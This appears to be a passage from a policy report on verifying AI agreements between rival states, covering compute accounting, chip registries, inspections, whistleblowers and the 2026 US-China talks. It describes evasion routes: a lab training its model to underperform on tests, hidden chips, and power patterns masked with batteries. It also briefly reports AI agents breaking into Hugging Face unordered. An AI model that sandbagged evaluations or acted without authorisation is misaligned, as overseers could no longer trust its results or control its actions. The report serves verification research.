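Until a limit is in force, developers could give exact scores to regulators and tell the public only whether their best internal model had passed certain levels, such as 0.70 or 0.80. Two rivals at 0.72 and 0.73 would then know that both were between those levels, but not that they were almost equal. Once a limit was in force, exact and frequent figures would be better, because delayed reporting would give a developer that was cheating time to build a lead.

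A foreign government can't read confidential reports to American regulators, so those reports don't reassure it. But the American government could use them to work out what it can honestly promise. China would need checks between states to decide whether to believe such a promise.

### What a small laboratory could prove

A small laboratory that no law covers could still invite an evaluator to test its best model. The evaluator would not need the training code, but it would need problems the laboratory had never seen, its own software for running the model, and the right to publish the result whatever it was. It should disclose who paid for the test and what it could not check.

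Such a test can prove that a laboratory is at least as capable as it claims, because a weak model can't solve hard new problems on demand. A frightened rival cares most about whether the laboratory is more capable than it claims. The test is much worse at ruling that out, because the laboratory could hide its best model or train it to do badly.

Computing records would help the evaluator check whether a laboratory has another large model it hasn't disclosed. A laboratory that rents 1,000 chips for a year can perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If it shows the evaluator a model that took 10^24 operations to train, it has accounted for only about one month of that computing. The cloud provider could confirm the total, and the laboratory could show when each of the other jobs ran and how many chips it used, without revealing what the code did. If hundreds of short experiments used the other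 eleven months, a second large model is unlikely. If one job ran on all the chips for five months, the evaluator should ask to test what it produced.

These records would not rule out chips rented under another name, or a model that the laboratory had downloaded and improved with little computing power. The evaluator could ask employees about both in private, and the laboratory could promise not to punish them for answering. A laboratory of fifty people has few employees to ask, but most of them would know if it had a second model.

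## Verifying agreements when projects can be hidden

A small laboratory that wants others to believe its claims can invite an evaluator in. Verification is harder for two rival governments that agree to limit AI, because each has to check laboratories that don't want to be inspected, including some it may not know exist. Each also has to admit the other's inspectors without revealing its own secrets.

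### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating only partly explains why states so rarely limit their weapons. A state could always prove its compliance by giving inspectors full access. States refuse because inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where to aim, which other forces are weak and whom to recruit as a spy. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

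In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to catch it. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat loses once the other side finds out. G is how much better off the cheat is with the weapon than if caught, and k is the cost of trying.

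Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, a 39 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to 94 per cent. If inspectors can't achieve more than a 60 per cent chance of detection without learning so much that an attack becomes tempting, an agreement can control only the slower weapon. AI research that might succeed within months would be closer to the faster one.

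Inspections can fail when they threaten the inspected side, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it still obstructed United Nations inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow it. The obstruction kept the inspections from reassuring anyone, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. American suspicion had some basis, since Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended.

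Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without them. But the great powers managed to limit battleships, because spies could count them without permission.

### Why AI is a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares attempts to control 24 military technologies. It finds that agreements fail most often when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology's military and civilian forms look alike, but it isn't used that widely. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow they weren't building a bomb. Because nuclear technology wasn't in use throughout West Germany's armed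 forces, the inspectors would have learned little about them.

Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and AI is widely used in both sectors, so an inspector who checked a military system would also see commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to control military AI to fail.

A limit on training compute would avoid part of this difficulty, because it would apply to every large model whatever its purpose, but governments would have to give up some civilian benefits. Verifying the limit could still expose secrets. An inspector in a data centre could learn how many chips a developer uses, how it connects them and how long its training runs last. An inspector with access to the software could also learn the training method or find a place to plant malicious code.

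Better technology doesn't necessarily help, since sensors that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. Even an exact count of chips wouldn't show who is stronger. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that, because AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are imprecise, two governments could both expect to win a war and so go to war.

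### Checking declared sites

Researchers have proposed many ways to check compliance without exposing methods. Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND reviewed these proposals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and concluded that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks, using security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. But many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against someone determined to cheat.

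The simplest proposal is a registry of who owns each advanced chip. It needs little new technology, because a few companies design most of these chips and know their first buyers. But no international registry exists, and chips change hands after the first sale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, enough for 140 laboratories with 1,000 chips each.

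A registry would also need China's cooperation. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it could buy because it was building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As China builds more of its own chips, American companies' sales records will cover a shrinking share of the chips it has.

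The time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be, even if its owner lies about its location, because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, counting the trip both ways, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software for this kind of check, which customers could choose to install. The check can often confirm which country a chip is in, but not which building it is in or what it is doing.

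Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre today if its owner let them in. Governments have restricted what inspectors see before. A 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, for example, limited when and where they could look. At a data centre, the owner could cover the screens and let inspectors pick racks at random and check the serial numbers on them.

Proving what the chips did is much harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and that the developer keep a full record of the run. To check the developer's account without taking the model away, inspectors could later pick a fingerprint, repeat a small part of the training on a secure computer, and see whether the result matched.

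Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned run. If inspectors examine the records of 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one of the 1,000. But this system is still being researched. Repeating the same training can give slightly different numbers, and developers might learn to forge records. It also doesn't cover chips the company never declared.

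### Finding undeclared sites

Governments can already use sales and customs records to look for missing chips. This works best against someone who needs 100,000 chips at once. A laboratory that needs 1,000 can buy them through several companies or use chips it bought before the agreement. Once the records no longer track a chip, a location check can't find it unless its owner connects it to the server used for the check.

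Satellites and electricity companies can spot a site that draws hundreds of megawatts. The small laboratory needs less than two megawatts, about as much as a large office building, and many ordinary businesses use that much. Software might one day recognise AI training from how power use rises and falls, but a developer could hide the pattern with batteries or by running other work at the same time.

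Intelligence services can intercept messages and recruit staff without a government's consent, and they may find a project that leaves no physical trace. Their record is uneven. The United States discovered much of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Defectors had also revealed the Soviet programme.

Whistleblowers are probably the best way to detect a banned project at a small laboratory, because most of the staff would know about it. California already protects some AI employees who report serious dangers. An international agreement would need more, such as an office abroad that accepts reports, rewards for true ones, and asylum for people who can't safely go home. Nobody has set up such a system for AI, and it would be least effective in countries where the state can punish an informant's family.

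### One escape among many

To prevent a dangerous project from succeeding, inspectors have to catch all of them. If they catch each one with probability p, and there are n independent projects, then

Probability that at least one escapes = 1 − p^n

| Projects | 50% chance of catching each | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 96% | 26% |

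If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching each hidden project, a single project escapes 10 per cent of the time. With ten projects, at least one escapes about 65 per cent of the time. To bring that back down to 10 per cent, inspectors would need a 99 per cent chance of catching each one.

Hidden projects are harder to catch when they finish quickly. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a project over two years, and the risk of discovery is constant, they have a 68 per cent chance of catching one that finishes in a year. With ten such projects, the chance that at least one escapes is 98 per cent.

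Who runs the projects matters a lot. If one government runs all ten, inspectors will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to show that the government cheated. A government that fears the consequences therefore has a reason not to start many. But if ten separate laboratories run the projects, one can continue even after the other nine are closed.

The projects' chances of being detected may not be independent either. One arrest could expose all ten if they buy chips from the same smuggler, and all ten could go undetected if they use a method that no inspector recognises.

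### Limits that weaken every year

A fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve, as do the reporting thresholds in state laws. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, then after two years a developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP could legally train a model that would take 10^28 FLOP today. If they become three times more efficient each year, it could train one that would take about 9 × 10^26.

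Governments could lower the limit each year to keep the same models prohibited. Suppose they want to ban any model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The table shows how many chips could train such a model in a year, at the speed used in earlier calculations.

| Years from now | Chips needed if methods improve tenfold a year | If they improve threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
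| 1 | 790 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 79 | 880 |
| 3 | 8 | 290 |

In the faster case, inspectors would be looking for a large data centre this year and a single server in three years. Coe and Vaynman expect smaller and more numerous sites to require more intrusive inspections, so each time the limit was lowered, the agreement would become harder to accept and to enforce.

The fall would probably slow under an agreement, because a limit on the largest training runs would leave small laboratories with fewer new models to learn from and researchers with fewer large experiments. Nobody has measured how much slower progress would be.

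In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft treaty that would go further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and restrict research that makes AI training more efficient. The argument for restricting research is that otherwise governments would have to keep lowering the limits as training methods improved, and would eventually have to inspect ordinary computers.

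Research is even harder to inspect than computing. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material at a few large plants, whereas work on a nuclear bomb itself is small, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. A ban on efficient training methods would be hard to verify for similar reasons. To enforce it, inspectors might have to read researchers' code and notes, which contain the secrets companies most want to keep. The ban could also stop harmless research that makes AI cheaper. Limits on large training runs are therefore a more practical place to start, although they would only delay the problem.

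### When weak security helps stability

Better security helps protect a company's models from theft, but it also makes it harder for foreign governments to see how far the company has got. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI's governance team consider a world in which states keep AI development slow by threatening sabotage. They think security in such a world would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it.

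They don't recommend this arrangement. They rate its risk of war as high and would prefer an international halt. They also doubt that the visibility would last, because it depends on frontier training needing many thousands of chips.

If security is weak, a spy who can read a company's test results may also be able to copy its model, and criminals may then steal it from the spy's government. The right level of security might not stay right for long, since AI is making hacking easier and criminals may soon manage what only states can do now. If AI Frontiers is right that American labs are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, weak security would reassure China much more than the United States.

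Governments would do better to share selected facts with each other, such as test scores and total computing use, while protecting the models. But if a company suddenly shuts out foreign spies before this exchange exists, a rival government may suspect that the company has something new to hide.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to hold government talks on AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to limit AI research or inspect each other's laboratories. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to start the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

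After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would share.

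The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. A government that finds foreign AI agents inside a hospital's computers has to decide whether another government sent them, and July's attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break into a company without anyone ordering it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an AI agent could trigger a warning. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. The American state laws don't cover a laboratory that stays below their compute threshold, so the US government might not hear about an accident there and would then be unable to warn China.

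Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said it would advance the Dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in every major military operation. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

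On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. The leaders discussed AI, but neither KJZZ nor The Straits Times mentions a separate session of officials, so it is unclear whether the Dialogue itself met by the November deadline.

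Neither side could easily verify the promise about military operations. A weapon that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software in minutes. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when states can't verify limits on a technology, they should make rules about behaviour instead. Under such rules, however, states may discover a violation only after the damage is done.

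American export policy may be making China's progress harder to see. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. If those companies move their work to Chinese chips at home, American officials will lose the records that foreign data centres keep.

Research on verification could be one of the easier subjects for the Dialogue. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that it may suit rivals particularly well, and cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to monitor nuclear tests. For AI, engineers from each country could try to hide a training run from the other's monitoring devices, using a purpose-built data centre that holds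 no company secrets. The paper warns that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly developed equipment, so each side would have to be free to take the devices apart.
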